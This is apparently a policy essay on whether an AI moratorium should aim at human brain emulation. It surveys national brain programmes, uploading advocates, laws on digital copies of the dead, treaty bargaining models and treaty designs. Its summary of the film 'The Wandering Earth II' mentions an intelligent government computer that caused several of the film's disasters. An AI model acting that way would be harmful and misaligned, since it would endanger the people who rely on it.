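President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to develop tools for recording and mapping brain circuits, mainly in the hope of treating diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy. Its budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. Some of its money supports a five-year, $150 million effort to develop methods for mapping a whole mouse brain, and emulation researchers need these methods as much as doctors do. Newer offers are small. A programme announced on 31 August offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, who had 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

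Mapping one human brain is projected to cost $86 billion, about 268 times the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget. American technology companies spend more than $86 billion on data centres every year, so the United States could fund the mapping if emulation became a national priority, which it has never been.

American intelligence agencies have shown more interest in how the brain computes. From 2016 their research arm, IARPA, paid about $100 million for a project to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The project's stated purpose was to find better machine-learning methods by studying the brain's wiring, which is the kind of spillover that critics of emulation research fear.

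In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital brain". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) describes a plan to scan roughly 100 people for about 140 hours each over five years and train an AI model on the results. Private donors, led by the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are funding it. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes and describe them while scanners record their brain activity. The institute hopes the project will guide personalised treatment, and Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) also presents it as a way to detect and treat brain disorders sooner.

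Each point in an MRI scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and the model would learn patterns from many people, so it would not be an emulation of anyone. The Transmitter reports doubts about whether even this model would be feasible or useful.

The European Union came closest to funding emulation as a goal. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, said in 2009 that researchers could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. In 2013 the EU chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programmes. A year later hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it, partly because they thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain. The project then replaced its leadership and put most of its effort into brain atlases, shared data and computing services. It ended in 2023, after spending about €607 million, without simulating a human brain.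 It produced EBRAINS, a research platform that the EU still funds, and computer models of individual patients' brains that French hospitals have tested for planning epilepsy surgery.

European officials would remember this if someone asked them to fund emulation for decades. Markram originally planned a generic human brain that would help scientists study disease and design computers, and nobody asked European governments to approve copying a particular person.

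China's national brain project began in 2021, with about 5 billion yuan (roughly $750 million) for its first five years. Its planners describe it as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces thought, and the wings are brain disease and brain-inspired computing. In 2025 seven government bodies published a plan for brain–computer interfaces, which aims for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three world-class companies by 2030. Official ethics guidance prioritises restoring lost abilities and allows researchers to explore enhancement only under strict regulation.

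China also requires outside expert review of some AI research, under general ethics rules from 2023 that it adapted for AI in April 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists what needs this review, including systems that merge humans with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. Human emulation would plausibly qualify. China has the institutes and the review procedure to start an emulation programme quickly, but its brain project is designed to pass discoveries about the brain to AI research, which a pause would have to stop.

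Japan's government uses the boldest language. One goal of its Moonshot research programme, which began in 2020, is for people to be free by 2050 from the limitations of "body, brain, space, and time". The programme funds "cybernetic avatars" rather than uploading. These are robots and on-screen characters that living people operate from a distance, and its target is for one person to be able to run at least ten of them on a single task by 2030. At a Tokyo café, employees with severe disabilities already serve customers through small robots they control from home or from bed. A separate national project is developing digital models of the brain to study dementia and other disorders.

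Smaller programmes elsewhere are also mostly medical or scientific. South Korea has had a law to promote brain research since 1998. India's IIT Madras published a detailed atlas of the human fetal brain in 2024. Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology has helped fund Markram's earlier brain-simulation project in Switzerland, and an Abu Dhabi hospital is hosting a trial of brain implants by Elon Musk's Neuralink. Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £69 million on new ways to treat brain disorders. Public money has therefore paid for many of the tools that emulation needs, but nearly always for other purposes.

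### The people who want uploading, and their critics

Most people who openly want to upload minds work outside government, and many are American transhumanists. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, predicted in 2005 that uploading would succeed by the end of the 2030s. Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly, hopes to eventually emulate a human.

Nectome, another American company, is a small test of how institutions react when brain research is openly aimed at uploading. Its founders developed a way to preserve a brain's fine structure with chemicals, and the US National Institute of Mental Health granted them $960,000 for work on preserving and imaging whole brains. In March 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nectome wanted to embalm terminally ill customers, which would kill them, in the hope that someone could later upload their memories. Twenty-five people,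 including Sam Altman, had paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list. Within weeks of this publicity, although the science had not changed, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research contract with the company, citing the weak scientific case and Nectome's public statements. A lethal procedure for paying customers is an extreme case, though, and a government that scanned donors' brains after death might meet less resistance.

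Transhumanism has opponents on the American right and left. In 2004, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called it one of the world's most dangerous ideas, arguing that altering human nature could destroy the basis for equal rights. President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon campaigns against it as a project of technology billionaires. On the left, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that transhumanism descends from eugenics and still shapes the leading AI companies.

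These critics matter to a pause because they also oppose the race to superintelligence. Bannon signed a public call to prohibit its development in October 2025, and Gebru and Torres want developers to stop trying to build general AI. But uploading is among the things they most dislike about Silicon Valley. If supporters of a pause made uploading its purpose, they would probably lose some of their most motivated allies and gain a smaller group of transhumanists, most of whom would rather build AI than stop it.

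Russia has its own tradition. The cosmists were a loose group of thinkers who followed Nikolai Fedorov in hoping that science would defeat death. Some, including the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, expected humanity to spread through space. In 2011 Dmitry Itskov, an internet entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative, which planned to reach immortality in four stages:

1. By 2020, a robot body that a person controls by thought.
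2. By 2025, an artificial body that keeps a transplanted human brain alive.
3. By 2035, an artificial brain that can receive a person's mind.
4. By 2045, a body made of light, like a hologram.

Itskov asked the United Nations for support. The first two dates have passed without the promised bodies, and the plan never became state policy.

Russia's leaders seem more interested in living longer in their own bodies than in uploading. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up President Putin and President Xi talking about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. That year Russia also began a national health-technology project that includes research on ageing. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, warned senators in 2015 that elites could use new technology to create "service people", a subspecies designed to obey.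 An official who thinks this way might want emulation for Russia and still refuse to let a rival develop it.

### Digital copies of the dead

*The law of digital afterlife* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the commercial "resurrection" of dead people is most advanced in China. Companies typically use AI to make a talking likeness from photographs, recordings and a family's memories. They don't scan a brain, so the likeness reproduces how someone looked and spoke but cannot recover how they thought.

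AFP's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* (2026) describes two customers of one such company, Super Brain. Zhang Xinyu, who was depressed after her father died of cancer, talks online with his avatar and says it makes her feel "fully recharged". Some of her friends worried that she would never move on. Another family ordered an avatar of a man killed in a car accident and used it to hide his death from his elderly mother, who believed she was on a video call with her son. A clip of the call spread on social media in April 2026. A related hashtag drew more than 90 million views, and some people called for stricter rules.

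This trade is a small part of Chinese AI. China's whole "digital human" industry, which includes many avatars that sell products, was worth 4.1 billion yuan (about $600 million) in 2024, up 85% in a year, according to a figure cited by AFP. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) puts the country's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, nearly 300 times as much.

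The government has responded by regulating the trade without banning it. In April 2026 China's internet regulator published draft rules on digital humans that would require clear labels, consent from anyone whose likeness a company uses, and respect for the interests of the dead. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) explains that fines would reach 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) only where a violation endangered life or health and caused harm. The draft had not taken effect by early August, when Chen Bing's *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026) urged the authorities to bring it into force soon.

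The courts moved faster, and on 7 September the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles on AI disputes. 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), a report by state television, says one article lets close relatives sue if someone makes or uses a dead person's digital likeness without permission and harms that person's name, image or reputation. 人民日报's *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's main newspaper, notes that China still has no general AI law, so judges have to apply existing laws. Here, existing law gives control of a dead person's likeness largely to the family.

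A third set of rules, in force since 15 July, covers AI companions. According to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, these services are supposed to "assist" and "serve" humans and must remind users that they are talking to AI. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives. Scientific research is exempt if it involves no continuing emotional interaction.

Nobody wrote these rules for emulation, and applying them to it would cause problems. The draft defines a digital human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance, so it would probably cover an emulation that appeared on a screen but might not cover one without a face. 段 and colleagues point out that when a person withdraws consent, the provider must deregister the digital human made from their data. That is a sensible protection for someone whose avatar appears in an advertisement, but applied to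 an emulation, it could let the volunteer have a working mind shut down, and the emulation would have no say. The rule that AI must serve humans also fits badly, because the emulations in a pause for emulation would be senior researchers whose judgement people had to trust.

In *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, Huang, a philosopher in Wuhan, attributes the Chinese demand to several motives, including the wish for immortality, emotional attachment and the hope of preserving a person's wisdom. Huang worries about dignity and dependence but recommends ethical supervision rather than prohibition. Of these motives, the hope of preserving wisdom is closest to what advocates of a pause want. But the paying customers AFP describes wanted comfort or a kind lie, which an avatar can provide without being conscious or intelligent.

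People in other countries buy or watch similar copies:

- In 2020 a South Korean broadcaster filmed a mother meeting a virtual recreation of her seven-year-old daughter, who had died.
- In 2024 the Taiwanese musician Bao Xiaobo used AI to recreate the voice and image of his dead daughter.
- In India, the party that governed Tamil Nadu presented speeches by an avatar of M. Karunanidhi, its late leader, in the same year.
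- In 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI version of a dead man address the person who had shot him, at the sentencing for manslaughter.

Japan had an early backlash against recreating the dead. In 2019 the public broadcaster NHK had a recreation of the singer Hibari Misora, who died in 1989, perform a new song on its New Year's Eve show. The musician Tatsuro Yamashita called the performance blasphemous.

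Familiarity with these copies could make uploading seem less strange. It could equally lead people to see a digital person as a product that says what the family wants to hear. That would make it harder to persuade them that an emulation deserved rights or could be trusted with alignment research.

### A Chinese blockbuster about banning digital life

The best-known Chinese story about uploading is *The Wandering Earth II*, a 2023 film that took about 4 billion yuan at the box office. The state-owned China Film Group helped produce it, and Chinese officials chose it as the country's entry for the Oscars. In the film, the Sun is about to expand and destroy the Earth. Some people want to build thousands of giant engines and push the planet to another star. Others support the Digital Life Project, which would preserve humanity by uploading minds. The world government chooses the engines and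 bans digital life, despite violent protests.

The University of Technology Sydney essay *Wandering Earth II* (2023) describes China as favouring the engines in the film and America as favouring digital life, and interprets the outcome as putting humanity ahead of technology. Global Times' *'The Wandering Earth II' is rooted in Chinese culture* (2023) praises the film as a story about unity. According to LSE's *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview* (2024), the producers aimed it mainly at Chinese audiences, unlike the first film. The film therefore gives some idea of what the state was happy for its own public to see.

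But the plot is much more favourable to uploading than the ban suggests. One of the heroes, the engineer Tu Hengyu, has lost his young daughter in a car crash and illegally loads a digital copy of her into a powerful computer. Tu later drowns while trying to restart the internet, which the engines need, and his digital copy finishes the job with help from his daughter's. The Earth survives because two people broke the law against digital life. Meanwhile, the intelligent computer that the government kept developing turns out to have caused several of the disasters.

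The film's world government therefore outlaws uploading and continues with AI, almost the opposite of pausing AI to pursue emulation. Viewers could easily conclude that it chose wrongly.

*The Disaster Empire in The Wandering Earth 2* (2025) argues that the film uses the constant threat of catastrophe to combine authoritarian government with capitalism, and includes the digital afterlife in that criticism. Opponents of a moratorium could raise a similar objection to inspections and research bans that governments justified by the risk of extinction.

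Tens of millions of people in China have watched a popular film about whether a world government should allow uploading, so the subject is neither unfamiliar nor forbidden there. The film's popularity is not a substitute for a poll of public opinion.

### Enthusiasm for AI and implants stops short of digital persons

The table gives an example of each attitude for the main powers. The right-hand column needs the most caution, because only some of its entries record a decision against digital persons. The entries for Russia, Japan, South Korea and India show only that the state has never tried to create a digital person.

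| Power | AI | Neurotechnology as medicine | Digital persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads in frontier models | Regulators have allowed trials of implants for paralysed people | Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood |
| China | Wants AI to reach 90% of society by 2030 | National plan for brain–computer interfaces | Relatives can sue over harmful, unauthorised copies of the dead |
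| European Union | Announced a plan in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI | Brain models for epilepsy surgery | Parliament rejected legal personality for AI |
| Russia | Putin wants to lead in AI | State programme for "NeuroNet" devices | The 2045 Initiative never became policy |
| Japan | Law to promote AI | Digital brain models for dementia | Moonshot avatars stay under a living person's control |
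| South Korea | Law to develop the AI industry | Long-standing brain research law | Recreations of the dead are private services |
| India | Prefers innovation to restraint | Fetal brain atlas | Avatars of dead politicians are campaign material |
| Gulf states | Building very large data centres | Neuralink trial in Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia gave a robot "citizenship", with no clear legal effect |

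Europe has debated legal personhood for machines most openly. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be liable for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take it up. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience, and that their only task is to serve humanity. China's rules for AI companions use almost the same formula, although China and the EU disagree about much else in technology law.

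The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also declares human dignity inviolable and prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. An emulation has no body or genes of its own, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. Opponents would still cite the ban, because both technologies deliberately copy an existing person.

Saudi Arabia looks like the exception. At an investment conference in Riyadh in 2017, it announced that a talking robot called Sophia had become a citizen. Officials never explained what rights this gave the robot, and the announcement is best understood as publicity for the conference. It shows that a government can welcome the idea of a digital person without accepting any obligations towards one.

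All these decisions concern AI or robots, and lawmakers may feel differently about a copy of someone they knew. They might also find it convenient to say that emulations are not persons. A government could then own them, run them at high speed and delete them without changing any law. That would make a research programme easier to start, but it would also permit the abuse that people in Thornton's study feared most, if emulations can suffer.

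### The nearest thing to an international position

No international agreement on emulation appears to exist. The closest texts protect living people's brains and the data that comes from them.

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. These protections would probably cover a volunteer's brain scan, but they don't specify whether the emulation made from it has any rights.

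In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that governments can use to write their own policies. It could still influence later laws. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* compares it with UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI, which partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

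The official summary of UNESCO's neurotechnology recommendation, by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, does not mention emulation. It defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. The recommendation would therefore cover recording a volunteer's brain, but probably not running the finished emulation, which has no nervous system. A wiring map of someone's brain would count as neural data, which includes information about the nervous system's structure.

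Several of the recommendation's provisions would still be awkward for an emulation programme. The summary calls for free and informed decisions and forbids any pressure to use neurotechnology. Volunteers would have to decide before anyone knew what being emulated was like, perhaps believing that humanity's survival depended on them. According to Inside Privacy, the recommendation also calls on states to prohibit enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. A government hostile to emulation could argue that an accelerated copy undermines all three. A supportive government could answer that the recommendation promotes research for the good of humanity and lets each state decide which enhancements to allow.

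UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI comes nearer to a position on digital persons, because it advises states not to give AI systems legal personality. All 193 member states at the time adopted it, including China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States had already left. It rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Taiwan is not a member. Two of the six governments whose refusal would most damage a moratorium will therefore be outside UNESCO, which wrote both recommendations.

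## Would governments agree to a moratorium whose purpose is emulation?

There is no international position on emulation, so diplomats would have to negotiate one in the same treaty that halted AI. Governments would probably find that treaty harder to accept than a plain pause, which each could sign for its own reasons. A pause for emulation would commit them all to a technology that none has asked for and that some might try to develop before the others.

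### Every treaty needs approval twice

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators seek a deal with foreign governments (Level I), and each needs approval from the people at home who could block it (Level II). A government's "win-set" is the set of deals that would get this approval. Agreement is possible only where all the parties' win-sets overlap, so anything that shrinks one of them makes failure more likely.

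Approval at home can come without a vote. Putnam counts any group whose cooperation a deal needs, such as a government agency or a trade union, among those who ratify it. His example is Japan's military, which had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's leaders don't need voters to approve a treaty, but they would need the armed forces, the technology ministries and the big AI companies to carry out a halt.

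All the parties must also approve the same text, so if legislators in one country change it, the negotiators have to reopen the talks. An American senator who wanted to halt AI but objected to uploading couldn't just strike out the emulation clause and vote for the rest.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to stop controlling its oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the step that foreigners were demanding, but it couldn't win the argument alone. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, publicly resisted a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without these domestic allies.

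An AI pause has domestic allies in the United States, where some members of Congress have proposed one. Emulation seems to have no sizable allies in any of the governments whose agreement is needed. A few companies and donors want it, but no ministry, large party or major industry appears to, so foreign pressure for it would get little domestic support.

A government can also break its word because it can't get approval at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Other governments may find this hard to tell from cheating. It becomes more likely as the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, shrinks. American presidents would have to uphold a thirty-year halt across seven or eight terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and later gave notice of withdrawal again.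 Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that an American promise would still hold in 2050.

Domestic opposition can still help a government negotiate abroad. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state warned Panama several times that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. American negotiators could use religious opposition to uploading in the same way, for instance to insist that Americans supervise every scan. If Chinese negotiators also said they were constrained at home, there might be no terms that both sides could get approved.

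### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues model only the foreign half of this bargain, but they show precisely what it depends on. Their two states can end up with one of three payoffs:

- Winning the race safely is worth 1.
- Losing it safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be greater than 1.

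In this model, a state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, safely and more slowly, so a "pause" is a delay and not a permanent ban.

Suppose the rival is pausing. A state does at least as well by pausing too if

*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both states behave the same way. *B*, the benefit of cutting corners, equals (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, where σ measures how uncertain the race's result is.

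Suppose two evenly matched states (*q* = 0.5) are in a winner-takes-all race. With σ at 0.1, one of the settings the paper uses, *B* is 1.5 and the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A joint pause is therefore stable if both governments think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if *C* were above about 8.9. Between those two values, each state would race if it expected the other to, so the result depends on whether each government trusts the other to comply.

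Sharing the benefits of AI makes a pause easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a stable joint pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8.

The model leaves out much that matters for a real treaty. Its two states choose once, face the same cost of catastrophe and have no domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect that adding more states would make a pause harder. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what value any government puts on *C*. They argue that the perceived danger is rising, but their evidence is mostly expert letters, American polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. None of this shows what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe now.

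The paper doesn't discuss emulation, but its formula gives a rough idea of how a race for it might go. Suppose two states have halted AI and are deciding whether to race to emulate a human brain, with a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%. The threshold for a stable joint pause on emulation rises from 1.6 to 2.9, while *C* itself would probably be lower because an emulation disaster might not cause extinction. The safety that makes emulation an attractive alternative to AI would therefore also make racing more tempting and restraint harder to agree on. But cutting corners would bring less speed, so the value of *C* at which a state would hold back alone falls from 8.9 to 5.2.

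### A pause with a destination

Naming emulation as the purpose of a moratorium would give governments an end point to promise voters. They could also report progress along the way, as researchers emulated the brains of flies, then mice, then monkeys. Finke says that most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end eventually, since a permanent halt would forgo AI's benefits. Finke adds that some people see the lack of agreement about how to end the limits as a barrier to any treaty.

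Governments that want advanced technology might like a moratorium that gives them something to build. China, Japan and the Gulf states could present emulation as the next great scientific project, and chip suppliers could expect new customers. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, running one emulation in real time would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The limiting factor is the memory needed to store the state of the synapses, the connections between neurons, so South Korea's memory makers would have a commercial interest in emulation.

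The officials who negotiate and carry out treaties may also be keener than their publics on a moratorium aimed at emulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about prioritizing safety over innovation. Officials with similar views might prefer a treaty that offered a new technology to one that only took one away.

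However, governments that had waited decades for emulation might then face calls for a second pause. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which an AI pause leads to work on human whole brain emulation (WBE). A fictional company, OpenMind, has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and is preparing to emulate people. A small "WBE safety" community warns that emulations with the wrong values could threaten humanity's survival. Others are reassured because people have mostly managed to teach human brains human values. This disagreement is close to the debate about AI that the first pause was supposed to settle.

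### The race could move to brains

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson explains why emulations would be valuable. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, but a copy of a trained emulation could start work at once, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories made the hardware. Hanson thinks that if the hardware were cheap enough, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. His later book, *The Age of Em*, describes copying one trained emulation a million times to get "an army of workers", in an economy that could double every few weeks.

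*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that one state with a decisive advantage in AI could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". The same could happen if only one state had millions of fast, loyal emulated experts.

Hanson doesn't see clear military implications beyond the general risks of rapid change. Soldiers with recent backups wouldn't need to fear death, but to him this is just another case of cheaper labour, and we can infer little from it about whether attack becomes easier than defence. He seems too relaxed about this, since a defence ministry would surely notice that a rival could make a thousand copies of its best codebreaker and run them day and night.

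The gains from emulation would be small at first, though. The LessWrong essay's central estimate is 20,000 H100s for each emulation, which would have cost about $625 million at 2025 prices. A brigade of 4,000 emulated soldiers would need the equivalent of 80 million H100s, twice the world's projected stock at the end of 2026. One per cent of that stock could run about 20 emulations, which might be enough for a valuable research team but wouldn't transform an economy or win a war.

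A long pause could greatly increase the advantage of achieving emulation first. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, hardware that costs $625 million today would cost about $150,000 in thirty years. Hanson warned in 1994 that delay would make the change more sudden, because cheap computers would already be available when the first upload arrived. He also warned that sudden changes bring a greater risk of military instability. A treaty that limited the world's stock of chips would reduce this danger, but it would also make the emulations less useful.

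Inspectors would have a good chance of catching anyone who secretly ran an emulation. Even the low estimate for running one, 10,000 H100s, is 625 times the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Scanning would be easier to hide. The LessWrong essay estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and between 1,500 and 4,000 workers, roughly the workforce of one large factory. The draft treaties track chips but don't track microscopes, so a government could scan its chosen volunteers in secret, store the data, and run the emulations after leaving the treaty.

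Governments that suspected this might not wait. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Their reasoning would also apply to emulation, with scanning plants and stored brain data as likely targets. According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state can race for superintelligence without serious risk of a great-power war only if its adversaries don't realise how important the technology is, can't see the project, or believe they can win. A treaty that named emulation as its purpose would make every government realise how important emulation was.

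### Whose brains, and who controls the copies

If emulations kept the values of the people they were copied from, as supporters hope, they would presumably keep their loyalties too. The US Senate would be very unlikely to let copies of Chinese Communist Party members decide whether a superintelligence was safe, and the Chinese government would object just as strongly to copies of American military researchers.

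Even if each country had the same number of volunteers, one volunteer could become a thousand copies. The treaty would have to limit the copying, speed and editing of emulations, and specify who could switch one off. It would also need a way to resolve disagreements between an emulation and the government that had supplied the volunteer.

States would also dispute whether an emulation was accurate. The LessWrong essay argues that scientists understand how neurons send signals much better than how the connections between them change over hours and days. An emulation that modeled those changes slightly wrong might resemble the original person after years of taking drugs, with altered learning, emotions and personality. A government might accept that risk in an emulation of its own citizen but not in a rival's.

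Theft would be another danger. Hanson warns that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, they could make millions of illicit copies and work them as slaves. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that developing emulation openly would be safer if people could secure the computers that ran it, but might be more dangerous if computers are unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour openness. After the AI break-ins of 2026, governments would probably be less willing to assume that their computers were secure.

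Making emulation the purpose would also make the pause harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that a country's scientists aren't doing forbidden AI research, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. A pause for emulation would have to separate permitted from forbidden research within neuroscience, since the discoveries the treaty encouraged could also improve AI.

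Even a finished emulation could break the draft treaty's limit on training runs if it learned from experience. By the LessWrong essay's estimates, an emulation performs 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 to 39 days.

### A new objection at home

Opponents of a plain pause can already argue that it would cost money, slow medical research or help China. If emulation were the stated purpose, they could also say that the government wanted to copy people's minds. Most Americans opposed uploading when surveyed in 2023, and religious conservatives have defeated public funding for more familiar kinds of research.

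The goal of emulation could also divide people who support a pause because they fear for their jobs. Hanson expects ordinary workers' wages to fall because uploads would compete with them, although he thinks total wealth would rise and governments could compensate the losers. A union that backed a pause to protect its members would have little reason to back one intended to produce workers who never slept and could be copied by their employers.

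Others would object for the sake of the emulations. *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that emulation research could be extremely valuable if it made emulation likely to arrive before other forms of advanced AI, but warns that it could create artificial sentience. People who want an AI pause partly to prevent the creation of minds that can suffer might be among the first to oppose a pause meant for emulation.

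### What the purpose does to the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how much these objections could matter. Suppose a pause needs the agreement of six governments (the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan), each decides independently, and each would accept a plain pause with probability 0.5.

| Effect of naming emulation | Calculation | Chance that all six accept |
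|---|---|---|
| Plain pause, no purpose named | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| All six become less willing | 0.4⁶ | 0.4% |
| Two become keener and four less willing | 0.7² × 0.4⁴ | 1.3% |

In the last row, two governments are considerably more likely to agree, but the treaty is still less likely than before because every member has a veto and the other four are less likely to agree. The two governments' probabilities would have to rise to about 0.78 to offset that drop.

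Governments don't decide independently, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The United States and China would each sign only if the other did. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection, so they would probably follow Washington. A serious AI accident could also change the positions of all six governments at once.

Suppose instead that the United States and China each accept with probability 0.5, and that each of the other four joins with probability 0.9 once both have agreed. The chance of a treaty is then 0.5² × 0.9⁴, or about 16%. If emulation lowered the American and Chinese probabilities to 0.4 each, the chance would fall to 10%. If it raised them to 0.7, the chance would rise to 32%. Enthusiasm in Japan or South Korea would matter much less, because those governments would probably join anyway. The American and Chinese reactions therefore matter most, and at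 present emulation seems unlikely to make either government more willing.

The chance that all the required governments accept a moratorium can't be higher than the chance that the least willing one does, however closely they follow each other's decisions. If the moratorium's purpose is so unpopular in one required country that its government has only a 10% chance of accepting, the treaty has at most a 10% chance, even if every other government supports it.

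### Signing one text for different reasons

Governments often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The American Congress wanted to save money. Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States and Britain in return for their promise not to build new fortifications at certain Pacific bases. The limits held for over a decade, until Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

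Seven of the twelve original members of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them. The treaty bans military activity, and nothing in it counts as recognising or giving up a claim, so governments with incompatible positions could all sign.

An AI moratorium could work the same way. Scher and colleagues point out that people who don't share their fear of losing control of AI might still support a halt to prevent mass unemployment, war or misuse. The United States could sign to keep AI out of terrorists' hands, and China to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. Advocates of emulation could support the same text, hoping to use the time for brain research. Stating that goal in the treaty wouldn't strengthen the halt, and would give everyone else something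 to object to.

If governments signed a pause without agreeing on its purpose, they would probably argue over what they had agreed to when somebody asked to end it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has led to a similar argument. It combined the superpowers' wish to stop the spread of nuclear weapons with other countries' wish for nuclear energy and eventual disarmament. More than half a century later, its members still argue about whether the nuclear powers have done what they agreed to.

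### Four ways to write the treaty

Finke examined nine arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified the conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead set out how a single state could leave. A moratorium that ends once emulation is achieved, which is one of four possible designs, would therefore be unusual.

| Design | When the halt ends | If emulation proves impossible |
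|---|---|---|
| Emulation named as the purpose | When the parties agree that a human emulation works | The treaty loses its purpose |
| No stated end | When all the parties agree to end it | The halt continues |
| End conditional on safety and public consent | When experts and the public accept that AI can be safe | The halt continues and other research can still end it |
| Plain pause with a separate joint emulation programme | On the pause's own terms | The programme closes and the halt continues |

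A moratorium whose purpose is emulation would have the clearest goal, but it would invite abuse. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to meet the condition for lifting a moratorium whether or not the danger had passed. An AI company could pay for a crude emulation just to end it. The first state to succeed at emulation would also have a large influence over when the moratorium ended, and under MIRI's draft it could leave on twelve months' notice.

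Finke rates a moratorium with no stated end well for clarity but poorly for sovereignty, because under the general law of treaties a state usually can't leave an agreement that has no exit clause unless the other parties consent. This design also makes the pause look permanent, which would put off governments that want AI's benefits eventually. But it doesn't force anyone to take a position on uploading.

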